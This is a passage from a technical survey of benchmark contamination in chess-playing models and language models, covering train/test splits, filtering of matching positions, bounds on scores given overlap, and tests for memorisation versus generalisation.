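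Splitting by player loses many games because the two players in a game can fall into different groups. If the builder reserves 10% of the players for the test and players meet at random, both players are in the training group in 81% of games and in the test group in 1%. The builder has to discard the other 18%, which have one player from each group. A player with two accounts, or two spellings of a name, can still end up in both groups.

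#### By date

A split by date uses games up to a certain month for training and later games for testing. The monthly Lichess files make this easy. If there are no duplicates, the split also keeps all positions from a game in the same set.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained Maia on games up to November 2019 and reserved December 2019 for testing. They divided the players into nine rating bands, with 12 million training games and 10,000 test games in each. They left out the first 10 plies of every test game because many players know their first moves by heart. They also left out moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the player's clock. Each test set still had about 500,000 positions.

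With a date split, one test set can serve for several models. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained models on Lichess games from 2023 to December 2025 and tested them on 1,500,029 positions from May 2026. They also compared one of their models with Maia-3, a later Maia model trained by another team. Because the May games were more recent than either team's training data, Dziwniel and Lu did not have to search Maia-3's training set for those games.

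Taking test games from a later date guarantees that the games are new, but many of their positions also occur in earlier games, because players in May 2026 still choose openings that were popular in 2023. Walker and Lyons also split their games by date, and more than a fifth of their test positions still occurred in the training games.

Leaving out the first 10 plies, as in the Maia test, removes much of this overlap but not all. Walker and Lyons' training set was about as large as the one for each Maia model, and their test games followed some training game for 11 plies on average. Simple endings recur as well. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues collected positions that occurred more than 10 times, nearly all came from the beginning or end of a game.

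Dziwniel and Lu describe a date boundary but no filter for recurring positions. This matters little for their main result, which compares two models trained on the same games, one of which could also see the players' clocks. That model predicted 56.19% of human moves and the other 55.46%. Familiar openings should have helped both about equally, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. Overlap matters more for the 56.19% figure itself, which includes positions that the model has probably seen many times.

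Positions should be split by the date of their source game. Lichess may publish a puzzle in 2026 from a game played in 2019, and a model trained on the 2019 games will have seen the position. The puzzle file doesn't give the game's date, so the builder has to look it up through the link to the game. Dates in merged collections also need caution, because a copy of a game with the wrong year can end up on the wrong side of the split.

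### Three ways to remove a matching position

Whichever split the builder chooses, some test positions will still occur in the training set. There are three ways to remove such a match.

| What to drop | What stays in the training set | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The test item | Everything | A smaller test with fewer common positions |
| The matching training position | The rest of the game | Small, but the answer may remain |
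| Every training game that reaches the position | Other games | Anything from one game to hundreds of millions |

*Dropping the test item* is the simplest option, and the only one once the model is trained. But it changes what the test measures. Common positions are the most likely to match training data, so the filter removes openings and simple endings first and leaves mostly middlegames. If the model's score then falls, the reason may be that the remaining positions are harder.

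*Dropping the matching training position* works well when the training data consists of separate positions, such as puzzles or engine evaluations, because deleting a record also deletes its answer. Nearby positions from the same game may remain, so they are worth deleting too.

Removing a single position works badly when games are stored as lists of moves, because cutting one ply from the middle of a game makes the later moves meaningless. A developer can exclude the model's prediction at that ply from the training loss, but the move is still part of the input when the model predicts the next one. For puzzle 00sJ9, the model would no longer be trained to predict the 36th ply, but that ply would still be in the input for the 37th. If Black played the rook check in the source game, the solution is still in the training data.

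*Dropping every training game that reaches a test position* is the most thorough method. Shen and colleagues did this for their 1,480 test puzzles and for the 156,000 puzzles they used in later training. They replayed every game in the pretraining corpus and deleted any game containing a position that matched a puzzle position. This removes the source game, its copies, and any game that reached the same position by a different order of moves.

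The position key contains only the pieces and the side to move. Because it omits castling rights and en passant, a few positions match even though their legal moves differ. The filter therefore deletes some extra games but misses no real match, which is the safer error.

The method probably deleted little training data in this case. The corpus has 54 billion tokens at four per move, which makes 13.5 billion plies, or between 200 and 265 million games. If each of the roughly 157,500 puzzle positions occurred only in its source game, the filter would delete less than 0.1% of the corpus. The actual share depends on how many puzzles come from well-known opening traps, which occur in many games.

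Shen and colleagues removed duplicates among the training and test puzzles by comparing starting positions. Some overlap may remain, because two puzzles from different moments of the same game have different starting positions, so one could be in the training set and the other in the test set. A builder can prevent this by grouping the puzzles by the game identifier in their links before splitting them.

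### The price of one opening position

Deleting every training game that contains a test position removes a very large share of the training data if the test includes a common opening position. If the test includes the starting position, it removes the entire training set.

Counting legal moves gives a minimum for how many games contain the most common positions just after the start. White has 20 legal first moves, so the most popular one must occur in at least one game in 20, or at least 397 million of the 7.95 billion standard games in the Lichess archive. At 51 positions per game, removing those games to protect one test item would discard more than 20 billion training positions. Black has 20 possible replies, which makes 400 combinations after two plies, and the most popular of these must occur in at least about 19.9 million games.

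The real losses are much higher, because players strongly prefer a few openings. They are also uneven across openings. A model trained without any games in a popular opening will play that opening badly, so its score on the test item would be a poor measure of how a normally trained model would do.

It is therefore best to count the matches for each test item before deleting anything. The search described in the previous section saves the game identifier for every match, so this takes little extra work. Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 test items each match fewer than 10 training games, and the other 10 match millions. The builder can drop those 10 items from the test and delete the fewer than 100,000 training games that match the rest. A second search should then find no matches. If it finds any, the filter and the search are probably using different keys.

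### Two sets drawn from one pool

A filter only helps if the builder applies it to every source of training data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek and tested their logical reasoning on 450 items from ProofWriter, a collection of deduction problems. They compared the other training sources with the test items but skipped ProofWriter because they assumed they had used it only for evaluation. But they found that part of the training data also came from ProofWriter.

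When Kirouane and Petrocheilos checked, 175 of the 450 logic items (38.9%) shared a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens with the training data. Their mathematics and common-sense tests had no such matches. Removing the contaminated logic items changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points. They take this variation as a sign that some models had memorised more than others. Part of the change could also have come from removing more than a third of the test, which may have made it easier or harder.

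The 38.9% is only an estimate of how many answers had leaked. It could be too high, because two logic problems can share a long phrase and still have different answers, or too low, because the search would miss a reworded copy of a problem. In chess, a position key avoids both errors because it identifies the position rather than the text around it.

To repair the test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos went back to the full pool of 1,326 logic items and dropped 782 contaminated ones, more than half, leaving 544. They could have kept far more by setting the test items aside before choosing any training data.

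They also had to search in English, because a later version of their training data included the English originals of the Greek questions. They compared these with their English tests and found no matches. Similarly, a chess game may be stored as PGN in one source and as a list of FENs in another, so the builder has to convert both to the same position keys before comparing them.

The same mistake is easy to make with the Lichess puzzle file. One member of a team may take a test set from it, and months later another may download the file again for training. To prevent this, the team can choose the test games once and save a list of their identifiers. Every program that prepares training data should read that list and exclude those games and any puzzles made from them. Training positions without a game identifier, such as those in the Lichess evaluation file, still have to be checked by position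 key.

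## Measuring the remaining overlap and its possible effect on a score

A test may share positions with the training data even after careful filtering, and sometimes a builder leaves shared positions in on purpose. Readers need to know how much of the score could come from these positions. The calculation starts from the *exact overlap*, the fraction of test items whose position key also occurs in the training data.

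### The overlap that ChessBench kept

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained models at Google DeepMind to judge chess moves without looking ahead. Their dataset, ChessBench, takes its training positions from 10 million Lichess games played in February 2023 and its test positions from 1,000 games played in March 2023. They removed duplicate boards within each set, which left about 530 million training boards and 62,829 test boards, and used Stockfish to evaluate the moves in every position. A separate test uses 10,000 Lichess puzzles.

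The training set also contains 14.7% of the test boards (about 9,200), mostly positions from the first few moves of a game. It contains only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting boards (133), probably because most puzzles arise later in a game.

Ruoss and colleagues kept the matching test boards because removing them would have changed the distribution of positions and skewed the results. Players repeatedly reach the same openings, so a test without them would not measure how well a model handles ordinary games. Filtering would also make the test depend on the training set. A training set of 100 million games would match more of the boards than a smaller one, so models trained on the two sets would be tested on different positions.

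But Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that they had already changed the distribution by removing duplicates. The starting position occurs in all 1,000 test games but counts only once. Keeping every copy of just that position would have raised the overlap to about 16%.

The training set also contains the answers for the matching boards, since Stockfish labelled the training and test positions in the same way. One of the paper's main claims is that the models generalise to new boards, and boards from the training set cannot be used to test that. Ruoss and colleagues could have kept every board and added a second score for the 85.3% that were not in the training set, with almost no extra work.

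Even so, the models probably memorised little. They went through the training data fewer than three times, and the training and test losses show no overfitting. Most of the test boards are unseen, so heavy memorisation should have made the test loss higher than the training loss.

### How far the overlap can move a score

The observed score and the overlap are enough to calculate limits for the score on unseen items. Write *a* for the observed score, *p* for the overlap, *s* for the score on seen items and *u* for the score on unseen items, all as fractions. The observed score is a weighted average of the other two:

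a = (1 − p)u + ps

Solving for *u* gives:

u = (a − ps) / (1 − p)

A reader who knows only *a* and *p* can still find limits for *u*, because *s* must lie between 0 and 1. The lower limit is (a − p)/(1 − p), which assumes the model got every seen item right. The upper limit is a/(1 − p), which assumes it got every seen item wrong. A lower limit below 0 becomes 0, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1.

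The first version of the paper reports a score of 93.5% on the puzzles for the largest ChessBench model, and the revised version of October 2024 reports 95.4%. The later score corresponds to about 9,540 of the 10,000 puzzles. The model's score on the 9,867 unseen puzzles is then between 95.3% (9,407 solved), if it solved all 133 seen puzzles, and 96.7% (9,540 solved), if it solved none of them.

| Test | Observed score | Overlap | Possible score on unseen items |
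|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench puzzles, revised version | 95.4% | 1.33% | 95.3% to 96.7% |
| ChessBench game boards, first version | 69.4% | 14.7% | 64.1% to 81.4% |
| Invented example | 60% | 14.7% | 53.1% to 70.3% |
| Invented example | 90% | 14.7% | 88.3% to 100% |

The upper limits are unlikely, because they require the model to fail on every test item it has seen. If a tester assumes the model did at least as well on the seen items as on the unseen ones, the observed score becomes the upper limit, and the range for the 60% example shrinks to 53.1% to 60%. This assumption can fail if the seen items are harder, or if the model learned blunders from the source games.

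Economists worked out these limits for data in which some records are wrong. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) proved that nobody can narrow them without further information. It also showed that the formula still holds if *p* is only an upper limit on the share of bad records, so a tester who is unsure about some matches can count them all as seen. The published version is *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Manski and Horowitz, 1995).

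Anyone who keeps the overlap to preserve the distribution needs a slightly different figure, the score the model would have had on the *whole* test if it had seen none of the items. Horowitz and Manski's limits for this score are a − p and a + p, because only the answers to the seen items could have been different. The range is 94.1% to 96.7% for the ChessBench puzzles and 45.3% to 74.7% for the 60% example.

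The same reasoning applies when comparing two models trained on the same data. If their scores differ by *d*, the difference on unseen items lies between (*d* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) and (*d* + *p*)/(1 − *p*). In the first version of the paper, the smallest of the three main models solved 85.5% of the puzzles and the largest solved 93.5%. On unseen puzzles, the larger model therefore led by 6.8 to 9.5 points, so the seen puzzles cannot explain its lead.

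These limits apply only to the puzzles in the test. A different sample of 10,000 puzzles could shift a score of 95.4% by about 0.4 points either way, so a reader who wants to generalise has to add that margin to the limits.

### What the overlap figure misses

The formula counts every item without a match as unseen, so its accuracy depends on the search. An exact search misses near duplicates, and it can also miss a source game because of the key it uses to compare positions. For example, ChessBench's models take the full FEN as input, including both move counters, and a search that used the full FEN as its key would miss many transpositions because their counters differ.

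For the puzzles, the 1.33% covers only the first board, although training on a later board in the solution could also have helped.

A tester can recalculate the limits with a larger overlap to check whether the conclusion still holds. It usually does when the score is high. The ChessBench model failed on about 460 of 10,000 puzzles. Even if half of the puzzles had appeared in training and every failure was among the other 5,000, the model would have solved about 90.8% of those 5,000. With the same overlap, a score of 60% would give a lower limit of 20%.

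A larger value of *p* doesn't account for the whole effect, because training on one item can also help with others. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained the small language model SmolLM2-360M on half of a set of 120 arithmetic questions, then compared its accuracy on the original wording and on rewritten versions. This training raised the advantage of the original wording by an average of 2 points compared with training on other arithmetic questions. But the advantage was no larger for the questions the model had seen than for the other half. In a case like this, the score on unseen items is also inflated, so the limits above apply to an inflated score.

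### Scoring seen and unseen items separately

The search has already flagged every match, so a tester who has the result for each item can directly calculate separate scores for the seen and unseen items and report both with the number of items in each group. Walker and Lyons reported accuracy only on unseen states.

Developers of language models often compare the score on unseen items with the score on the whole test instead. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, the model's score on the clean part of LAMBADA, a language test, was within 0.5% of its score on the full set. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses the same comparison and calls the difference the estimated performance gain. For SQuAD, a reading test, and MATH, a mathematics test, loose matching rules flagged a lot of contamination, but the estimated gain was zero.

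Let p be the share of test items seen in training, and let s, u and a be the scores on the seen items, the unseen items and the whole set. Then a − u = p(s − u), so the difference between the whole-set score and the unseen score is always smaller than the gap between seen and unseen items. With an overlap of 1.33%, even a 50-point gap would change the total by less than 0.7 points. When the overlap is small, a small difference between a and u is therefore weak evidence against memorisation, and the tester should report the gap between s and u.

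The gap is informative only when there are enough seen items. ChessBench has only 133 seen puzzles, so the model's score on them would have a margin of error of about ±3.6 points. The limits on the unseen score are more useful there because they are only 1.35 points apart. The game boards have about 9,200 seen items, so separate scores are much more useful than the limits, which are 17 points apart.

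Even with thousands of items, the gap between scores on seen and unseen positions may not be caused by memorisation, since seen positions come mostly from the opening. If the test is to predict human moves, these positions may be easier because many players make the same few moves, which can look like memorisation. If the test is to find Stockfish's top choice, they may be harder because several moves are almost equally good, and this can hide any memorisation.

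*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* also acknowledges that an easier clean subset could exactly cancel the effect of memorisation. It reports that the difference in score between the clean subset and the full test set was similar for large models and for small ones, which are unlikely to memorise much. The same comparison is useful in chess. If a small model has the same gap as a large one, the gap is more likely to come from difficulty than from memorisation.

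Groups of questions can differ even when the experimenter controls what the model sees. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted test questions into a model's training data between 4 and 144 times and held out 10,000 others. In one part of the experiment, they then trained the model on other data for a long time to see whether the effect of the inserted questions would fade. The effect remained significant for the questions repeated most and least often, but not for those in between. The researchers suspect that the odd result for the least repeated questions comes from differences between the groups.

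### Matching by move number and difficulty

A fairer comparison sets seen positions against unseen ones from the same stage of the game. The tester sorts the items into bands by ply and calculates the gap within each band. The overall gap is then the average across bands, weighted by the number of seen items in each. In this invented example, most of the gap disappears:

| Plies | Seen items correct | Unseen items correct | Gap |
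|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 14 | 210 of 300 (70%) | 68 of 100 (68%) | 2 points |
| 15 to 24 | 56 of 100 (56%) | 270 of 500 (54%) | 2 points |
| 25 and later | No items | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | No comparison |
| All | 266 of 400 (66.5%) | 838 of 1,600 (52.4%) | 14.1 points |

The raw gap of 14.1 points arises almost entirely because the seen items come from earlier in the game. The matched gap is 2 points, which would add only 0.4 points to the total score because 20% of the items are seen. The matched gap has a margin of error of about ±8 points, so a test of this size could not distinguish a small effect from none.

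The last band drops out because it has no seen items. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, show how unstable an estimate can be when two groups barely overlap. They compared models that could have seen a benchmark with models that were too old to have seen it, and the older models were also much weaker. For the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the estimated effect of exposure was positive with one way of weighting the questions and negative with another. The estimate was stable only for a benchmark on which the two groups had similar abilities.

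Positions from the same ply can still differ in difficulty. Lichess puzzles have a rating based on users' attempts, so a tester can match seen and unseen puzzles by rating. For other positions, the tester could measure how much higher the engine rates its best move than its second choice. The tester should choose the difficulty bands before looking at the model's scores, because it is easy to find bands that make the gap between seen and unseen scores vanish.

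Matching accounts only for differences that the tester thought to measure. A developer who controls the training can avoid this problem by adding a random half of the candidate items to the training data and holding back the rest. *LeakScale* (2026) applies this method to language-model benchmarks, on the grounds that an existing overlap seldom shows how the model would have scored without it.

Opoku and Banahene ran such an experiment on four language models. The models scored 25 points higher on leaked questions than on unleaked ones when the leaked questions kept the wording the models had seen, and 19 points higher when they were reworded. A search for exact matches would have classed the reworded versions as unseen.

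### An audit that removed nine rows in ten

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tests whether a chess model's improvement persists when overlapping games are removed. The model, MATILDA, predicts human players' moves by adjusting Maia-3's probabilities with the help of Stockfish's analysis. Carlson scores both models by negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is larger when a model gave a lower probability to the move the player made. For players rated 3000 or above, MATILDA's penalty is 21.9% lower than Maia-3's, which is a relative reduction and not a difference in accuracy.

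Carlson trained on the earlier 85% of each player's moves and evaluated on the rest. Each row of the data is one move by one player. Strong players repeat their openings, so in 23% of the evaluation rows at 3000 and above, the same player had made the same move in the same position in the training data. Removing these rows hardly changed the gain.

A less obvious leak occurs when two players in the dataset play each other, because one player's moves can be in the training set while the opponent's moves from the same game are in the evaluation set. The training rows include the preceding positions, so they also show how the opponent replied. Carlson therefore ran a second, stricter audit that excluded every evaluation row whose player, position and move occurred in any game that had contributed a training row.

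| Player's rating | Gain, all rows | Gain without repeated moves | Gain in the stricter audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | 11.6% | 10.7% |
| 3000 and above | 21.9% | 20.9% | 24.0% |

In the top band, only 3,510 of 36,650 rows and 43 of 105 players remained after the stricter audit. The 95% interval for the gain widened to 17.8% to 30.8%. Carlson concludes that no measurable part of the gain comes from game overlap. That is a fair reading, but the interval is wide enough that overlap could still contribute several points.

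The rise from 21.9% to 24.0% may come from a change in which moves were left in the test set, so it doesn't mean that overlap had been holding the model back. Across all players rated 2500 or above, MATILDA gains only 0.24% in the first ten plies and 3% to 4% from the middlegame on. In one part of the data, repeated moves made up 34.6% of the rows before ply 10 and 0.7% after ply 20. If the stricter audit also removed mostly early moves, a larger share of the remaining rows would come from later in the game, which would raise the average gain. That increase could offset a small loss from removing memorised material. Comparing the gains within bands of plies would show whether it did.

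Another of Carlson's experiments gives stronger evidence against memorisation. Carlson trained two versions of MATILDA on the same smaller set of rows, one with Stockfish's analysis and one without. For players rated 3000 or above, the version without the analysis improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, and adding the analysis reduced the penalty by a further 9.6%. Both versions could have memorised the same games, so the overlap cannot explain the difference between them.

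## Unseen positions that are still familiar to a model

A position key finds only identical positions, so a test with no exact overlap can still consist of problems that a model has already practised. One of the simplest patterns in chess, the back-rank mate, shows how:

`6k1/p4ppp/8/8/8/8/5PPP/4R1K1 w - -`

Black's king is on g8 behind its own pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White moves the rook from e1 to e8 and gives mate, because the rook covers the back row and the pawns block every other exit. Black's pawn on a7 plays no part. Moving it to a6 changes the key and leaves the mate intact:

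`6k1/5ppp/p7/8/8/8/5PPP/4R1K1 w - -`

The pawn could stand on any of six squares on its file. If Black had one pawn on each of the a-, b-, c- and d-files, there would be 6⁴ = 1,296 such boards, each with a different key but the same mate. A model could train on 1,295 of them and be tested on the last one, and the exact overlap would be zero.

Other small changes prevent the mate. For example, if Black's h-pawn is on h6, the king can escape to h7. A model that still outputs mate has probably recognised the pattern without checking whether the king can escape.

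Near duplicates can raise scores in other subjects too. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used 250 items from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and generated new stories with the same logical structure as half of them. After training on these new stories, the language model Olmo 3 improved from 66% to between 86% and 88%. It improved as much on the other half, whose items had no counterpart in this training. Its score on a related detective-story test stayed flat, which suggests the gain was narrow, although the model scored close to chance on that test.

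By contrast, in a similar experiment with programming problems, training on rewritten problems from one test also raised the score on another, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning to program. A higher score on the original test could come from either kind of learning.

### KinGPT and the mating patterns

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, raised this problem for chess with KinGPT, a language model with only 25 million parameters, trained solely on pairs of a position and its best move. Tang trained one version on Lichess puzzles, after removing every position whose FEN also occurred in the evaluation set, and another on games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself. The test had 300 puzzles, 100 each of mate in one, two and three, and a model had to find every move of a solution.

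| Training data | Positions | Puzzles solved | Legal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess puzzles | 13,341,057 | 71.9% | 98.5% |
| Engine games | 54,681 | 2.1% | 28.3% |
| Both | 13,395,738 | 74.5% | 99.5% |

The percentages of puzzles solved are midpoints of 99% confidence intervals. They correspond to about 217 puzzles for the first version and 3 for the second. ChessGPT, which has 3 billion parameters, solved 16.1% of the same puzzles.

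Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. KinGPT can only do chess puzzles, yet it beats much larger models, so a high puzzle score is poor evidence that a model understands the game.

Another interpretation is that learning patterns is a legitimate part of chess skill. Human players study mating patterns to recognise them on new boards, and Tang named the puzzle-trained version after *The Woodpecker Method*, a training book in which players solve the same puzzles repeatedly. A lookup table of the training positions would have solved none of the test puzzles, so KinGPT must have learned something that applies to new positions. A high score on new puzzles with familiar ideas would be expected under both interpretations, so the experiment does not show which is correct.

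The failure of the engine-game version doesn't settle the question either, because that version had 244 times fewer positions to learn from. Most of its answers were not legal moves. At roughly 70 characters per training pair, it went through its data more than 6,000 times, which favours memorising the examples over learning the rules. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of positions from puzzles and games. Tang also describes a filter by FEN but none by source game, so a test puzzle and a training puzzle could be neighbouring positions from the same game.

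A tester who controls a model's training data can test it on kinds of positions it has never seen. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a model with 270 million parameters on ChessBench after removing about 2.5 million unusual boards. On these boards, a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The model chose Stockfish's best move in 67.7% of puzzles with such boards, compared with 70.5% of ordinary puzzles, and 99.6% of its moves were legal.

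The model had clearly learned more than a list of boards, but a puzzle with an extra queen can still end in a familiar checkmate. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of the model's moves were legal and only 2.0% matched Stockfish's choice. Many moves probably win with that much extra material, so failing to match Stockfish is less serious there than in a puzzle.

### Three levels of familiarity

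Testers of commercial models cannot remove positions from the training data. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) instead estimates which positions a model is likely to know.

An initial coverage study used 50 simulated games in which both sides always played one of Stockfish's top three moves. It checked every position against the Lichess Masters database of more than 2.7 million games by players rated 2200 or higher. A position counted as covered if it was in the database or had at most seven pieces, because endgame tablebases contain all such positions. Coverage fell quickly after the opening, was lowest around move 30, when about 20 pieces were left, and rose again from about move 49.

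Pleiss and colleagues then built three sets of 500 positions:

- *Common openings:* positions that occur in at least 1,000 games in the Masters database.
- *Random play:* positions after ten random legal moves by each side, all absent from the database.
- *Random placement:* two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, also absent from the database.

The models received each position as a FEN and had to name the best move. Stockfish then measured how much the move worsened the position, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), up to 1,000. An illegal move also counted as a loss of 1,000.

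| Model | Loss, openings | Loss, random play | Loss, random placement | Illegal, openings | Illegal, random play | Illegal, random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 | 893 | 989 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 514 | 849 | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 | 441 | 838 | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 | 70 | 287 | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
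| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 207 | 729 | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 434 | 830 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT rows come from a robustness check that reads the moves in UCI notation, and the last two rows come from the main analysis, which reads standard notation. Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. Even with illegal moves excluded, none of the GPT models without extra reasoning beat a random choice of legal move in positions with randomly placed pieces.

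Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models depend on familiar configurations and generalise poorly beyond them. They consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position.

The same rules can be harder to follow in some positions than in others. The side to move is in check in 54% of the random placements and in 0.4% of the openings. A player in check must get out of it, so a model that overlooks the check will usually make an illegal move. Depending on the model, positions with a check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the random-placement set. Some of the effect remains in positions without a check, where the share of GPT-4o's moves that are illegal rises from 32.7% after random play to 51.7% with random placement.

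Move quality has the same problem. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that learned by playing against itself, made no illegal moves, but its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three sets, so they are not equally hard for a strong engine. This variation could reflect unfamiliarity as well as difficulty, because randomly placed pieces are unlike the games it learned from.

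The reasoning settings matter even more. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest settings, and GPT-5 did much better with more reasoning. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the first two sets, and its loss on random placements fell by about two thirds. Claude also had a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, which it reached on 200 of the 500 random placements. Excluding those answers, 54.3% of its answers in that set were illegal.

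Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss by 22.5% in the openings but by only 3.8% in the random placements. However, based on the losses in the table, the absolute reduction was larger in the random placements, at about 32.5 centipawns per move compared with 13.5 in the openings. The percentage is higher in the openings partly because the loss there was smaller to begin with.

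Pleiss and colleagues also assume that their test positions are absent from the training data. The Masters database has about one game for every 2,900 in the full Lichess archive, so a position's absence from the database is weak evidence that it is absent from the archive. The assumption is still reasonable for the random sets, because the random-play positions are 20 plies deep and Walker and Lyons' random games diverged from all 10 million of their training games after three plies on average. A larger problem is that the three sets also differ in material, pawn structure and number of legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot attribute the decline to familiarity.

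The tested models are no longer the newest, so the figures may understate how well current models handle unfamiliar positions. Anthropic, for example, has since followed Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Opus 5.5.

### Swapping the colours

A symmetry test changes how familiar a position looks without changing how hard it is. With the colours swapped, the back-rank mate becomes:

`4r1k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/P4PPP/6K1 b - -`

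Black now gives mate by moving the rook from e8 to e1. A model that works out its answers should do equally well on both boards, while one that recalled the first answer should do worse on the second, unless it has seen that board too.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to evaluate pairs of equivalent positions in centipawns. They used 500 pairs for each of four changes: a colour swap, a left–right mirror image, a half-turn of a board without pawns, and a description of the same position in words. After reversing the sign for colour swaps, they counted a pair as consistent if its two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other, about the value of a knight.

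| Model | Colour swap | Mirror image | Half-turn | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 77.4% | 76.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 65.2% | 3.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.8% | 97.4% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 50.0% | 71.0% | 9.0% | 88.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 34.0% | 42.8% | 10.6% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.2% | 27.2% | 3.6% | 59.8% |

Unanswered pairs count against a model here, which lowers Kimi K2 Turbo's figures because many of its calls failed. In one colour-swapped pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluated White as 4.5 pawns behind on both boards. This almost matched Stockfish's evaluation of the first board, but White was ahead on the second.

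These failures are not evidence of recall. Hu and colleagues took the positions for the colour swap from random play because a model was unlikely to have memorised them. If it had seen neither board, recall cannot have caused the disagreement. The half-turn results suggest that misreading the unusual FEN was one cause. The models often rejected legal boards as illegal, and in 818 answers they reported more than one king on a side that had only one.

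Engines can fail such tests too. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero gave different evaluations to equivalent positions. Researchers later found that Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched more deeply.

A symmetry test for recall needs a control group of new puzzles. Suppose a model solves 160 of 200 well-known puzzles but only 130 of their colour-swapped versions, and solves 150 of 200 new puzzles and 146 of their swapped versions. Swapping the colours lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points on the well-known puzzles and 2 points on the new ones. The extra 13-point drop is evidence of recall, provided the two groups are similar in difficulty and type.

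Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a network that always turns the board towards the side to move would give the same answer to the original and colour-swapped versions even if it had memorised the puzzle. Training on colour-swapped boards can have a similar effect.

### Distance thresholds

When the training data is available, a tester could try to remove every test position too close to a training position. This requires a measure of distance and a threshold. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah et al., 2025) uses two measures to make sure that its generated puzzles differ from one another. Both are based on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. It is applied to the board part of the FEN and to the principal variation, the line of best play that the engine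 finds.

Board distance can rank a position with a different answer as closer to the original than one with the same answer. In the back-rank mate, moving the a-pawn from a7 to a6 takes four edits and leaves the mate intact, while moving the h-pawn from h7 to h6 takes only three and ruins it. A threshold of three therefore removes only the h-pawn variant, when the tester wants to remove only the a-pawn variant. Any threshold high enough to remove the a-pawn variant removes both.

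Comparing the engine's lines works better here, because both positions with the mate have the line `e1e8`. But many unrelated positions also have a rook move from e1 to e8 as their solution, and the colour-swapped mate has the line `e8e1`, which doesn't match.

A large board distance doesn't guarantee a new idea either. In *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Lichess puzzles to generate new ones. They report an average board distance of 11.19 between the generated puzzles and those on Lichess, compared with 11.83 among the Lichess puzzles themselves. By this measure, the generated puzzles are about as original as those taken from human games. But the model generates puzzles for requested themes, such as a fork or a promotion, so their ideas are familiar by design.

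Other measures are based on what the pieces can do. Ganguly, Leveling and Jones search game archives for similar positions by comparing where the pieces stand, which squares they can reach and how the pieces are connected. *Similarity Measures based on Local Game Trees* (2019) compares the moves available in two positions and tests several such measures on chess traps. The more elaborate measures took longer to compute but made about as many errors as the simplest one. All the measures missed some traps and matched some positions that were not traps.

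Language-model developers have the same difficulty with text. Spiesberger and colleagues compared test items with training documents by cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in a model's numerical representation. Even among pairs scoring above 0.8, a very close match, only 60% to 85% were duplicates in content. Training on close matches that were not duplicates brought no comparable gain, so a filter based on similarity alone would remove a lot of harmless material.

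A better distance measure would reduce these errors, but it still could not separate copying from skill, because it compares positions rather than how the model reaches its answers. A model can calculate the solution to a puzzle that differs from a training puzzle by one pawn, or apply a remembered mate to a board that looks completely different. Raising the threshold until no familiar pattern remained would leave no ordinary chess in the test.

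A narrower search is still worthwhile because it finds the most obvious near duplicates. Comparing 10,000 test items with all 480 billion or so positions in the Lichess archive by edit distance would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ comparisons. It is much cheaper to generate the variants in advance:

1. For each test position, generate every board that differs by moving one piece to an empty square or removing one piece other than a king. A position with 20 pieces has 880 variants of the first kind and 18 of the second, before illegal boards are dropped.
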